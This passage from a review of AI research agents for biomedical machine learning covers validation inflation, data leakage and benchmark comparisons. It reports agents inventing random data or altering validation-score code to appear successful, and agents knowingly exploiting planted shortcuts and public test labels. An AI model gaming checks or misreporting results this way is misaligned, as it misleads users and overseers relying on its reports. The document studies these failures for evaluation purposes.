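The general agents failed every time, even though the researchers gave them instructions for matching the columns and gave HarmonyCell none. But inconsistent files can't explain the whole difference, since AIDE's failures came more often from the model than from the data. HarmonyCell also has a library of suitable model parts and a fixed format for the models it writes, both of which could prevent errors.

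In a fairer test, Huang, Tsoi and colleagues removed only the standardising step. They made three versions of one dataset, with increasingly inconsistent labels and values. Without the step, most errors came from processing the data and designing the model, whereas with it only modelling errors remained. This is better evidence that inconsistent files were a cause of failure, although they added the inconsistencies themselves. All the original datasets came from a collection that curators had already standardised, so files straight from a laboratory could be harder.

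In the false successes, the agent invented random data or changed how the script calculated the validation score so that it could finish. A benchmark that checked only for a score at the end would have counted these runs as completed.

Standardised files did not guarantee good predictions. HarmonyCell's models beat the best expert model on three of four datasets, judged by the correlation between predicted and measured changes in gene activity. On the fourth, they scored 0.49 and the best expert model scored 0.55.

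### Testing each program cheaply first

BioDyad, a system by Du, Al Ghiffari and colleagues, tackles a wider range of errors. Before full training, it runs each new program in a trial that takes little compute but keeps the same features, type of model and output format. The program has to run without an error, report a validation score and write a submission file. If it fails, BioDyad records the error and returns to its main search, so it does not get stuck in a repair loop. Programs that pass go on to full training and validation. At the end, the system retrains the best one on all the labelled data, and uses the earlier version if retraining fails.

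These trials serve a similar purpose to the checks between steps in Agentomics-ML, but BioDyad applies them to every candidate program. One task was to predict which proteins in a group called kinases a molecule would affect. The backbone model added new descriptions of each molecule but miscounted their total length. The program reserved 9,058 columns for 9,078 numbers, and the trial caught the mismatch in 1.09 seconds. The agent corrected the size and kept the new descriptions. The repaired program took about two and a half minutes for its trial and ten minutes for the full run, and reached an AUROC of 0.921 in validation.

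The trial may have saved less than ten minutes, because the full program would also have crashed when it reached the faulty line. A trial can even take longer than the full run, as in a task on cancer drugs where the trial took 35.1 seconds and the full run took 22.8. Trials save the most time when an error would otherwise appear late, for example when a script trains for an hour and then can't write its predictions.

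Du, Al Ghiffari and colleagues tested the parts of BioDyad separately on 16 tasks in chemical biology and disease prediction, using GPT-5.4 with two hours per task. In the table, "discovery" is BioDyad's search of biomedical databases and tools, and "memory" is its record of earlier attempts. The last column gives the share of full program runs that worked, which is not the task completion rate because one task can involve dozens of runs.

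| Version | Discovery | Memory | Cheap trials | Mean score | Programs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLEvolve | No | No | No | 0.718 | 55.1% |
| MLEvolve with discovery | Yes | No | No | 0.697 | 46.7% |
| BioDyad without discovery or memory | No | No | Yes | 0.665 | 71.5% |
| BioDyad without memory | Yes | No | Yes | 0.736 | 66.5% |
| BioDyad without cheap trials | Yes | Yes | No | 0.733 | 61.5% |
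| BioDyad | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.763 | 80.9% |

Adding small trial runs raised the share of working programs by 16 to 20 percentage points in all three comparisons and reduced the number of failed full runs by 40 to 58 per cent. These results are fairly convincing because they rest on hundreds of programs per version. The mean scores are less convincing because there are only 16 tasks, so one extra failure can lower the mean by 0.05. That is more than the 0.03 drop in BioDyad's mean score when its trial runs were removed.

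### Why added knowledge can lower the score

MLEvolve did slightly worse with biomedical discovery than without it. Using extra knowledge requires extra code, which creates more chances for mistakes. A program might have to match drug names between two databases, calculate new features and combine them with the old ones. The kinase program failed when combining the features. Without memory or low-compute trials, adding discovery increased the number of failed program runs from 248 to 358.

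Searching for knowledge also takes time, and the results may not help. In the cancer drug task, BioDyad added six features calculated from measurements it already had. The new program ran correctly but scored 0.9555 on validation, compared with 0.9556 without the features. Du, Al Ghiffari and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned these relationships from the original measurements. The two runs took only about a minute, but the agent had also spent time coming up with the idea and writing the code.

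However, more crashes do not fully explain MLEvolve's lower score. With discovery, it tried more programs, and the number that worked rose slightly, from 304 to 314. Its mean score rose from 0.538 to 0.599 on the disease tasks but fell from 0.898 to 0.795 on the eight chemical biology tasks. One failed task among those eight would be enough to cause that drop.

When BioDyad plans a new program, it retrieves up to two related plans that failed, along with some that worked, so the backbone model can avoid repeating a mistake. Adding this memory to discovery raised the share of working programs by about 15 percentage points, with or without low-compute trials. The version that used low-compute trials without discovery or memory had the second-highest share of working programs but the lowest mean score of the six versions.

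## Why do working models predict poorly on new data?

A program can run without errors, pass every format check and report a high validation score, yet produce a model that predicts poorly for new patients. During a run, the agent has little besides the validation score to judge a model by. If that score overstates how well a model performs on new data, the agent keeps the wrong model and has no reason to look for a better one.

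A score can be too high for two reasons. Let $V$ be the model's validation score, $A$ the score it would average on unlimited new data from the same sources, and $B$ the score it would average where people will actually use it. Then

$$V - B = (V - A) + (A - B)$$

A model can score worse on new data than it did in validation for two reasons. The first is that its validation score was too high, mostly by luck, and this error grows when the agent tries many models and keeps the one that scored best. The second is that the data the agent has differs from the data the model will be used on. More validation data from the same sources reduces the first problem but not the second.

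### Samples that belong together

Suppose 100 patients each give ten tissue samples, and the model has to tell whether a patient has a certain disease. The agent sets aside 200 of the 1,000 samples at random for validation. Nearly every validation sample then comes from a patient who also has samples in the training set, since the chance that the patient's other nine samples were all set aside too is less than one in a million.

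Samples from one person resemble each other, so the model can do well by recognising the person and repeating the label it learned for them. If it recognises the person in 90 per cent of the validation samples, and is right 70 per cent of the time on the rest, its validation accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.97$$

A new patient offers nothing to recognise, so accuracy falls to 70 per cent.

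A grouped split fixes this by putting all of a patient's samples in either the training set or the validation set. If the agent held out 20 whole patients, it would see a score near 0.70. That score is less biased but also less precise, because 200 samples from 20 people contain less information than 200 samples from 200 people. If the model tends to get all of a patient's samples right or all of them wrong, the standard deviation of the validation accuracy is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 20} \approx 0.10$, compared with about 0.03 for 200 unrelated samples.

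Proteins cause the same problem because members of a family, which descend from a common ancestor, share much of their sequence and often their function. A model can therefore copy the answer from the nearest relative in its training set. To measure how well the model predicts on a new family, the agent has to hold out entire families from training.

The right split depends on how people will use the model. A clinic that only monitors the same 100 patients could reasonably use the random split. The agent therefore needs to know the model's purpose and which samples belong together, but it can't learn either from a folder of images with no patient numbers.

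### New hospitals, rare cases and new drugs

A grouped split by patient does not protect against batch effects. Suppose hospital A supplied 90 per cent of the diseased samples and hospital B supplied 90 per cent of the healthy ones, with equal numbers of each. A model that detects only which hospital's scanner made the image will be 90 per cent accurate on validation patients from A and B, and useless at hospital C. Holding out a hospital would expose the problem. But if A had supplied every diseased sample and B every healthy one, no split or statistical correction could separate the effect of the disease from that of the scanner.

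An average score can also hide a group on which the model fails. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a benchmark from September 2026, avoids this in a task on classifying birds photographed against different backgrounds by scoring the model on its worst group. Claude Opus 5 reached 70.67 per cent accuracy on that group. A model that relied on the background could have a much higher average accuracy than that.

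A model's detections are also less reliable when the cases it looks for are rarer in the new data than in the validation set. Suppose a model detects 80 per cent of the molecules that are active against a disease and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the inactive ones. On a validation set with 100 of each, it flags 80 active and 5 inactive molecules, so 94 per cent of the molecules it flags are active. In a library of 10,000 molecules with 100 active ones, it flags 80 active and 495 inactive molecules, so only 14 per cent are active. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how common the active molecules are. The genomic datasets that Martinek and colleagues used have equal or nearly equal classes, so a good score on them doesn't show how many false alarms a model would raise across a whole genome, where enhancers are much rarer.

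Sometimes the new data differ in kind from the training data. For a dataset on how cells respond to drugs, Huang, Tsoi and colleagues made two tests, one with cells that were absent from the training data and one with drugs that were absent. When only the cells are new, the model has at least been trained on the drug's effect on other cells, whereas it has to infer a new drug's effect from other drugs. A random split tests neither case, because the same drugs and kinds of cell appear in both the training and test data.

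### How a long search overrates its winner

Choosing the best of many models by validation score inflates that model's score, even when the data are split correctly. Suppose an agent has 50 equally good candidates, and each validation score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest of the 50 errors is on average 2.25 standard deviations above zero, so the chosen model appears about 0.022 better than it is.

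The table gives the average inflation for models that are 80 per cent accurate.

| Validation samples | Noise in each score | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.062 | 0.090 | 0.121 |
| 1,600 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

The size of the validation set matters more than the length of the search. Picking the best of ten models on 100 validation samples inflates the score more than picking the best of 500 models on 1,600. Many biological datasets are small, and a grouped split reduces their effective size further, so a long search is most misleading on these datasets.

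In practice the inflation is usually lower than in the table, because similar models make mistakes on the same samples. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 would halve it.

An inflated score does no direct harm if the candidates are equally good, but noise does harm when it makes the agent choose a worse model. If one model is truly 0.01 better than another, and each score has independent noise of 0.01, the worse model will score higher about 24 per cent of the time.

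Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how such mistakes affect results on MLE-bench Lite. They ran AIDE's greedy search for 24 hours, with 20 repeats of each competition. The medal rate implied by the search's own validation scores kept rising, while the true medal rate on the test data levelled off and then fell slightly.

When the scaffolds chose the final program by its test score, which no real user could do, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. When the test score also guided the search from the start, the total gain was 9.4 points for Monte Carlo tree search and 16.6 for AIDE's greedy search. So for the tree search, nearly all of the loss came from the final choice, when the agent submitted a worse program than one it had already written.

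These gains are upper limits. Choosing a program by its test score partly selects for luck on the test data, so some of the 9 to 13 points would disappear on a third set of data. Toledo and colleagues propose submitting the three programs with the best validation scores and counting the best result. This recovers about 10 points, but that gain is also an upper limit for the same reason, and a laboratory would need new labelled data to find out which of the three to use. It is still normal to submit only the program with the best validation score, as Ko and colleagues did in October 2026.

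### Is it overfitting or bad measurement?

Several of the same researchers later tested a different explanation, that validation scores can be unreliable. In most scaffolds, each program computes its own score on its own split of the data, so a high score may come from an easy split or a bug in the scoring code. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that produced perfect validation scores whatever the data. Since no program could beat a perfect score, the search made no further progress.

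In their remedy, the scaffold splits the labelled data once, into 80 per cent for training, 10 per cent to guide the search and 10 per cent to choose the final program. It hides the labels of the last two parts from the agents and computes every score itself in a separate environment. They tested this on 30 MLE-bench competitions with Gemini 3.0 Pro as the underlying model, and the figures are mean leaderboard percentiles.

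| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed split, hidden labels, outside scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Agents using self-reported scores did not improve with two more days of searching, while those using the new procedure kept improving even though they had less data to train on. By these figures, the gain from the new procedure was 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, but the paper's discussion gives slightly lower gains of 13.0 and 18.4.

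Programs chosen on the data that guided the search became better on the test set as the search went on, whereas they should have become worse if the agents had been memorising those data. Choosing the final program on the untouched 10 per cent instead made only a marginal difference. The paper lists the double use of one validation set among the causes of the gap, but its experiment suggests that inconsistent scoring is the main cause. However, the experiment changed the split, the labels and the scoring together, so it can't show which of them matters most.

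Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, also found little overfitting. They let Claude-based agents improve models on eight datasets, including one of gene expression, for up to several hundred attempts each. The agents saw only the validation score, not the validation examples. Validation scores stayed close to the scores on a second hidden set throughout.

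They also tried giving the agent a single bit after each attempt, telling it only whether the new model had beaten the best so far. The agents did at least as well on hidden data as with full scores, on all eight datasets. The restriction has a further use, because it puts a limit on how far a score can be off. If the agent makes at most 50 attempts and the search stops after seven improvements, then with 95 per cent probability the error at the $j$-th improvement is no more than

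$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{49}{j-1}, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{0.05}{7}$$

Here $n$ is the number of validation samples, and $N_j$ counts the patterns of "better" and "not better" that could have led to that point. With 5,000 samples, the limit is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 100 samples, the limits are 17 and 33 points, too loose to be very useful. The measured gaps on the five classification datasets were 0 to 1.9 points, much smaller than the limits, but those datasets had 5,000 to 50,000 validation samples, and few biological studies have that many.

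Newer agents also seem to keep improving on new data when an outside program does the scoring. In AutoResearchExam, agents work for 24 hours on each of 29 research tasks and see only validation scores. Bespoke Labs found that the average score on hidden test data rose throughout the 24 hours, although scores sometimes dropped within individual runs.

The results of Hambardzumyan and colleagues and of Bertran and colleagues are encouraging about $V - A$, the part of the gap that comes from luck. They provide much less information about $A - B$, because both teams drew the data for searching and for checking at random from the same source. If that source had ten samples from every patient, hiding the labels would not help, because the agent could still train on nine samples and get credit for recognising the tenth.

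### Do agents notice faulty data?

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced this kind of fault. They generated tables with 50 numerical features, gave agents a training set and a public test set, and told them to get the best score on the public test set. Each table contained a shortcut that worked on the public test set but not on a second, hidden test set.

In the first task, many samples share a source, such as a user or a device, as the tissue samples above share a patient. The value to predict for a sample from source $e$ is

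$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

A model can learn the first term from the features $x$. The second, $b_e$, is a fixed offset for each source, unrelated to the features. The agent can estimate it for training sources by averaging each source's values, which improves the public score. The hidden test set has only new sources, so these estimates don't help there. In the second task, the public test samples have near-copies in the training set, so a model can copy the answers. In the third, the labels are random, so the correct conclusion is that there is nothing to learn.

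LLM judges read the records of seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and decided whether each final solution depended on the shortcut.

| Planted fault | Solutions that relied on it |
|---|---|
| Shared sources | 82.5% |
| Near-copies | 72.5% |
| Labels with no signal | 16.3% |
| All tasks | 57.1% |

Overall, the problem was more common with small datasets. The rate fell from 70.7 per cent with 100 samples to 47.9 per cent with 100,000, perhaps because the genuine pattern is easier to learn from more data. The task with shared sources did not follow this trend.

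Most of the agents appeared to recognise the shortcuts they used. A further LLM judge examined the runs that had relied on a shortcut and, for six of the seven agents, found signs in at least 88 per cent of those runs that the agent had recognised the issue. The agents had been told to raise the public score, and the shortcut raised it. That instruction probably explains only part of the behaviour, because when Prasad and colleagues added a rule against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources, the average rate of shortcut use fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. GPT-5.4 improved most, from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent, and four models showed no significant change. Asking the agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

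Rules seem to work better when they forbid a specific act. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) studied agents whose users saw only the score on a labelled public file and kept pressing them to raise it. It reports 403 runs that exploited the file, across 34 tasks and 13 agents. An explicit instruction not to use the public labels mostly stopped this. An agent can easily tell whether it is reading a forbidden file, but deciding whether an identifier column will still be useful in next year's data takes more judgement.

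Agents can also miss problems because nothing prompts them to look. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, gave agents raw data with known hazards, such as unconverted units, sources that disagree, and a list of companies that omits those that failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 warned about roughly 74 per cent of the hazards. When its scaffold made it plan for possible hazards before starting, the figure rose to 90 per cent, and its mean task score rose by about a quarter. Having the agent criticise and redo its finished work accounted for only about 6 per cent of the improvement. The tasks involved preparing data, and the agents had no score to optimise, which may be why a prompt to think about hazards helped here and not in BAITBENCH.

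Wrong labels are harder to plan for, though agents sometimes find them. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two agents working separately on Quran recitation data flagged the same training example as probably mislabelled and declined to fit it. Human reviewers later confirmed the error. This single case doesn't show how many errors agents miss. Agents rarely detect data that someone has deliberately falsified. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), no combination of agent and prompt detected the false dataset more than 14 per cent of the time. Agents that noticed something odd tended to attribute it to an honest mistake in the methods.

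Separate checks are more dependable, at least for code. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a system that combines automatic tests with an LLM reviewer. Its developers planted 65 defects in AI-written code, and the checks stopped 64 of them. Reviewers that caught more defects also rejected more sound changes. This result may not apply to shared patients and batch effects, because they are faults in the data, which the code may handle exactly as intended.

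Whoever checks an agent's research needs to see how the agent worked. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), an LLM checked research by AI systems for data leakage. It was right 45.5 per cent of the time when it read only the finished paper, which is no better than guessing, and 80 per cent of the time when it also had the logs and code.

### Default methods that throw the signal away

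A model can also predict poorly because the agent removed the useful information before training. The validation score can still be accurate, but it will be low, and the agent may not know that a better representation of the data exists.

Preprocessing can discard information the model needs. Shrinking a photograph of a leaf to 224 by 224 pixels is harmless, but if an agent does the same to a pathology slide 100,000 pixels wide, each new pixel covers about 446 old ones in each direction. A cell 40 pixels across then takes up less than a hundredth of one pixel's area, and no model can recover its shape. With gene measurements, a common default is to keep only the genes that vary most between cells, which can drop a gene that marks a rare cell type. With paired RNA sequences, counting the short patterns in each one discards their positions, and with them the information about which letters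 line up. The best Agentomics run on such pairs succeeded after the agent switched to a grid that kept this information.

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested 18 agents on biomedical tasks and found that the agents strongly favoured the same popular tools instead of adapting to the task. For example, they kept choosing Harmony and scVI to combine single-cell data from different batches. Popular tools are often a sensible first choice, but a tool that removes differences between batches can also remove a real biological difference if, say, one laboratory processed all the treated cells.

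Agents can spend hours without questioning such a choice. Bespoke Labs took 200 rounds of work from each of nine models and estimated how many rounds only tuned the settings of an existing method. The share was 55.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. Tuning is often worthwhile, but it cannot recover information that the representation has discarded. Fable also had one of the best overall results, although Bespoke Labs cautions that tuning less may not be the reason. Fable may also have done some tuning between submissions, where it could not be observed.

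Agents can also default to methods that worked on past tasks. HarmonyCell, the single-cell system of Huang, Tsoi and colleagues, stores such methods but starts from one only if the new task is similar enough. Otherwise it begins its search without a template, so that a method suited to one kind of data does not bias the search on another.

### When an agent's method does transfer

The best evidence that agents can find methods that generalize comes from a protein method. AutoScientists tuned it on the coronavirus spike protein, and Gao and colleagues then applied it to all of ProteinGym. On the spike protein, the rank correlation rose from 0.747 to 0.840. That gain alone would be weak evidence, because it was measured on the same data the agents used to tune the method.

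The other datasets are a much better test because they weren't used for tuning. The average gain across the whole benchmark was 0.043, a little under half the 0.093 gain on the spike protein. Some of the original improvement was therefore specific to that dataset, but a good deal of it generalized.

The method transferred to other proteins, but it trained a new model for each one, using the labelled mutants that ProteinGym's supervised test supplies. The result doesn't mean that a model trained on the spike protein could predict the effects of mutations in another protein without new measurements.

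Bertran and colleagues found that much of what agents discover can be passed on in this way. They had an LLM compress each agent's strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens, or about two dozen words. A fresh agent then tried to rebuild the model from the note and the training data, without access to the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, the new model scored better than the original or within 5 per cent of it.

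They also checked that a model could fail this test. In a separate experiment, they let agents see the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. Of the 102 models saved along the way, 38 had a validation score more than 10 per cent better than their score on hidden data. Working from a short note, fresh agents could not reproduce any of those 38, but they failed to reproduce only 6 of the other 64. A laboratory could run the same test on an agent's model before trusting it. The test would not catch a split that puts the same patients on both sides, because the fresh agent would train on those patients too.

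## How much of the drop comes from the tests themselves?

In September 2025, the scaffold R&D-Agent, using GPT-5, won medals in 35.1 per cent of its runs on MLE-bench. In December, the same scaffold and model had a mean percentile of 12.2 on the medical images of ReX-MLE. These results can't be compared directly, because a medal rate and a percentile are different measures and the two benchmarks compare agents with different people. Most comparisons between "structured" and "heterogeneous" data have similar problems. The alternative explanations for the drop range from very important to almost irrelevant.

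### One performance on several scales

Suppose an agent enters the 400-team leaf competition, and the winning team's method is also the best published one. The table shows how different benchmarks would score four finishing places.

| Place | Medal (MLE-bench) | HumanRank (MLE-Dojo) | Percentile (ReX-MLE) | Against the best published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Gold | 0.998 | 100th | Better |
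| 10th | Gold | 0.975 | 10th | Worse |
| 60th | Bronze | 0.850 | 0th | Worse |
| 300th | None | 0.250 | 0th | Worse |

In ReX-MLE, Kenia and colleagues rank agents against at most ten leading human entries, so finishing 11th and finishing last both give the 0th percentile. In a large competition, even a gold medalist can be at the 0th percentile on this scale, as the 12th-placed team would be in the cactus competition, which had 1,221 teams and 12 gold places. A bronze medal can be fairly easy to win in a small competition, since 80th place out of 200 teams is enough.

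The ReX-MLE percentiles cannot be converted into a medal rate, because more than half of the completed runs were at the 0th percentile and nobody knows where they would have finished among all the entrants. Martinek and colleagues compare agents with a single published result per dataset, so whether an agent "beats the experts" depends on how much effort earlier researchers had put into that dataset. One of the six expert scores was not far above guessing.

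The choice of human opponents can't explain the whole drop, because it doesn't affect the agents' raw scores. R&D-Agent's Dice score of 0.02 on stroke lesions is too low to be useful, whoever the opponents are. Kenia and colleagues also saw weak segmentation when they ran the same agents on Kaggle's medical competitions, so the problem in 2025 was not limited to ReX-MLE or its ranking. The choice of opponents also doesn't affect completion rates, so it can't explain why AIDE delivered so few working models on genomic data.

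### Could the models have seen the solutions?

Kaggle winners often describe their methods in public posts, and many share their code. A backbone model's training data may include this material, which would give the agent an advantage it would lack on a new dataset. If this contamination helps more on Kaggle than on biological benchmarks, it makes the drop look larger than it is.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues looked for signs of contamination in GPT-4o. They first measured how familiar the base model was with each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. For a document of $T$ tokens, familiarity is the average probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it:

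$$F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Text that a model has trained on tends to score higher. The researchers found no correlation between familiarity with a competition and the agent's performance, as there should have been if memory were behind the results. They then rewrote all 75 task descriptions to remove the competition's name, mentions of Kaggle and other clues. The medal rate was 8.5 per cent with the original descriptions and 8.4 per cent with the rewritten ones.

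The second result is imprecise. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −2.2 to +2.4 points. Recognising the competition could therefore have accounted for more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals without the experiment detecting it. The rewriting also left the data unchanged, and models can recognise a competition from its data. In early tests, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of Kaggle's well-known table of *Titanic* passengers, and it reproduced several more. They do not guarantee that their result will hold for later models.

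There is another reason to think contamination had little effect on the older agents. When Kenia and colleagues gave agents the winners' own reports, the agents' results got worse more often than they improved. If an agent in 2025 could not make good use of the winning method even with the report available, a partial memory of the method probably didn't help much either.

Agents in 2026 are much better at using written advice. In *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 160 Kaggle competitions and held out 12 as test tasks, one from each field. They had an LLM agent write notes on the winning solutions to the other 148. The notes raised an agent's average normalised score by 124 per cent, with statistically significant improvements on 11 of the 12 tasks. An agent that gains so much from notes on related competitions would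 presumably also gain from remembering the solution itself, so we can't assume that the reassuring results from GPT-4o hold for current models.

The experiment also suggests that advice from other Kaggle problems helps agents, even without contamination. In an energy-forecasting task, every run with the notes beat the best run without them, although none of the related competitions involved energy. Thousands of people have written up how they solved Kaggle problems, and much of their advice transfers. An unusual biological dataset may have few related problems with published solutions, which would make it harder for agents even in a test without contamination.

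An agent can also get solutions during the run, since some scaffolds search the web or come with a library of past solutions. Excluding the test competition by name is not enough, because solutions to related competitions can share code. Jin and colleagues describe two mathematics competitions in the same series, where a gold-medal notebook from the second reuses code from the winner of the first. They report that the MLE-bench leaderboard has paused new submissions, partly because of concerns about outside knowledge.

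The obvious remedy for contamination is to test agents on competitions newer than the models. In *TML-Bench*, Pinchuk (2026) tested ten open-weight models on four competitions with tabular data, the earliest from late October 2025. All ten models' training data ended before then, and the agents had no internet access. Every model produced at least five valid submissions in each setting, with time limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes, but Pinchuk left out any model that did not reach five. This shows that agents can build working models for clean tables they have never seen. However, the scores only rank the models against one another. Measuring contamination would require running the same agents on old and new competitions of similar difficulty. Nie and colleagues found that agents won far fewer medals on a set of mostly newer competitions, but those competitions were also harder.

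Biological benchmarks also risk contamination. The DNA datasets in the 2025 study had been public since 2023, and Martinek and colleagues say they can't tell whether the backbone models had trained on them. *AgentGA* (2026), a study of another Kaggle agent, treats comparisons between agents with the same backbone model as safer than absolute scores, because both agents share whatever the model memorized. Contamination is therefore an unlikely explanation for Agentomics-ML's lead over AIDE, since both used GPT-4.1. It could still distort the gap between Kaggle and biology scores, and probably widens it, because people have written much more about Kaggle competitions.

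### Faulty competitions and rejected runs

MLE-bench's maintainers list known faults in 11 of the 75 competitions:

| Fault | All 75 | Lite (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Files that the agent receives reveal test answers | 4 | 1 |
| Human scores are crowded together at the top | 3 | 3 |
| Errors in how the benchmark prepares the data | 4 | 1 |

The four leaks can add at most 5.3 percentage points to an agent's medal rate on the full benchmark, so they explain little of the rise since 2024. They matter more for evidence about unusual data, because three of the four affected competitions use such data. The tasks in those three are recognising gestures from several kinds of recording, locating smartphones, and outlining structures in kidney tissue. Unless someone has repaired the files, a high score on one of them is weak evidence that an agent can handle unusual data.

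The leaderboard relies on developers to report leaked test labels, and it has marked only Disarray and LoongFlow for them. In March 2026, a user complained that the published code of two unmarked agents also used test results, either to guide the search or to decide when to stop. One was Famou-Agent, whose developers had said it used only a separate validation set. If the complaint is correct, Famou-Agent's scores and the large gain between its two versions are not good evidence about scaffolds.

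Some teams screen their own runs. Li and colleagues reviewed Praxist's results on all 75 competitions and rejected 90,423 attempts over the whole project. Because later programs in Praxist build on earlier ones, one bad attempt can affect many later ones. On nine competitions, the researchers threw out the whole line of programs behind the best result and used a clean line instead, which lowered the medal on four.

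People also need to check the results of automatic screening. In 2024, the log checker used by Chan and colleagues flagged 14.1 per cent of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions for writing predictions by hand, but human reviewers found that all of these flags were false alarms. Screening is likely to become more important as models improve. *Identical Runs, Different Results* describes tests with a labelled public file in which stronger models exploited the file more often, and user pressure made them do so sooner.

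How results are screened can affect which agent ranks first. Claude Code won 55 medals in the comparison with Praxist, but five of its competitions had no accepted score and counted as failures. If all five had earned medals, the two systems would have tied at 60. Li and colleagues say that each Praxist result is the highest-scoring official attempt that passed the review. If "official" refers to scores on the hidden test data, as the wording suggests, Praxist's 80 per cent is an upper estimate, because a user would have to choose among the attempts without seeing those scores.

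Teams also leave out competitions for practical reasons, which can change an average considerably. Fusion's mean percentile was 47.2 on the 17 Lite competitions that Ko and colleagues kept. Counting the five they left out as zeros would lower it to 36.5. According to *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), Kaggle has also permanently closed the competitions on insulting comments and whale calls and removed their data, so new teams may report "Lite" scores for a slightly different set of tasks.

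### Unequal time, hardware and settings

Tighter limits on time or hardware do not explain the low scores on medical images. ReX-MLE has the same time limit as the standard MLE-bench set-up and a much more powerful GPU. R&D-Agent's medal rate of 35.1 per cent on MLE-bench came from 12-hour runs on an older GPU, so it had better conditions on ReX-MLE, where it appeared to do worse. Agents may still run short of computing power on ReX-MLE, but only because three-dimensional scans need more of it than most Kaggle data.

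The time limit more plausibly explains the drop on BioXArena, where agents get two hours instead of the 24 allowed on MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues found that AIDE with GPT-4o won many of its medals in the first couple of hours. Its medal rate was 8.7 per cent after 24 hours and 11.8 per cent in a separate experiment with 100 hours. A short limit probably lowers the quality of predictions more than the completion rate, since BioDyad completes nearly all the BioXArena tasks within two hours. The BioDyad tests also ran competing scaffolds on the same models, a control that few comparisons between studies have.

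The scaffolds' settings probably had a larger effect on the best-known result. Before testing AIDE on MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues rewrote its prompts to stress the need for a valid submission file. They also made the scaffold treat any program that did not write one as broken, and use this in choosing the final program. With these changes, AIDE made a valid submission in most of its runs, even with GPT-4o (54.9 per cent).

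Martinek and colleagues, by contrast, left AIDE at its default settings and changed the prompt only slightly, even though they required an inference script. AIDE had therefore been adjusted to produce the required output on Kaggle data, but hardly at all on genomic data. Since it also completed far more runs on biological data when it had to produce only predictions, the required output and the default settings probably account for much of the apparent drop in its success from Kaggle to genomic data. The backbone models also differed.

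Differences in model age also exaggerate the drop. The worst biological results date from 2025 and used GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, while the best Kaggle results are from 2026. Comparing them mixes the effect of the data with more than a year of progress. Later reruns on protein and medical data scored much higher, sometimes with the same scaffold.

### What can five runs show?

In 2025, AIDE failed all five of its runs on the paired RNA sequences of AGO2, but five failures are too few to show that it could never have handled the data. If its true success rate were $p$, it would fail five independent runs with probability $(1-p)^5$. At a success rate of 52 per cent, that probability is about 2.5 per cent, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 52 per cent.

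The comparison with Agentomics-ML is more convincing, because that scaffold succeeded in all five of its runs. Suppose the two scaffolds were equally reliable and five of the ten runs happened to succeed. There are 252 ways to distribute five successes among ten runs, and only two of them give every success to one scaffold. Fisher's exact test therefore gives

$$p = \frac{2}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{2}{252} \approx 0.008$$

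This only just passes a correction for testing six datasets, but chance is an unlikely explanation.

However, the test compares two scaffolds, so it doesn't show whether AGO2 was harder than the other datasets. AIDE's own results are weak evidence on that question. It succeeded in two of five runs on promoters and none of five on AGO2, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance if the two datasets were equally difficult ($p \approx 0.44$).

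The one-shot code provides better evidence. Seven models made 175 attempts on the other five datasets, and 44 (about 25 per cent) worked. All 35 attempts on AGO2 failed. If each attempt had an independent 25 per cent chance of success, all 35 would fail only about once in 25,000 times. The true odds are less extreme, since a model given the same prompt five times may make the same mistake each time. But only the dataset changed, while the models and the definition of success stayed the same, so this comparison is some of the clearest evidence that the data themselves caused runs to fail in 2025. It does not show which property of the data was responsible.

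Reporting the best of several runs also favors scaffolds that finish more runs, even if their models are no better on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above it. On promoters, AIDE had the higher mean accuracy, but Agentomics-ML had the higher best accuracy, 0.925 to 0.920, with three successful runs to AIDE's two. Martinek and colleagues publish both mean and best results, but their main text relies on the best.

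Even if a user could tell which run was best, comparing agents by their best runs would be fair only if every agent had the same total time. RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on seven research tasks, reports the best of several attempts under different time budgets, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results*.

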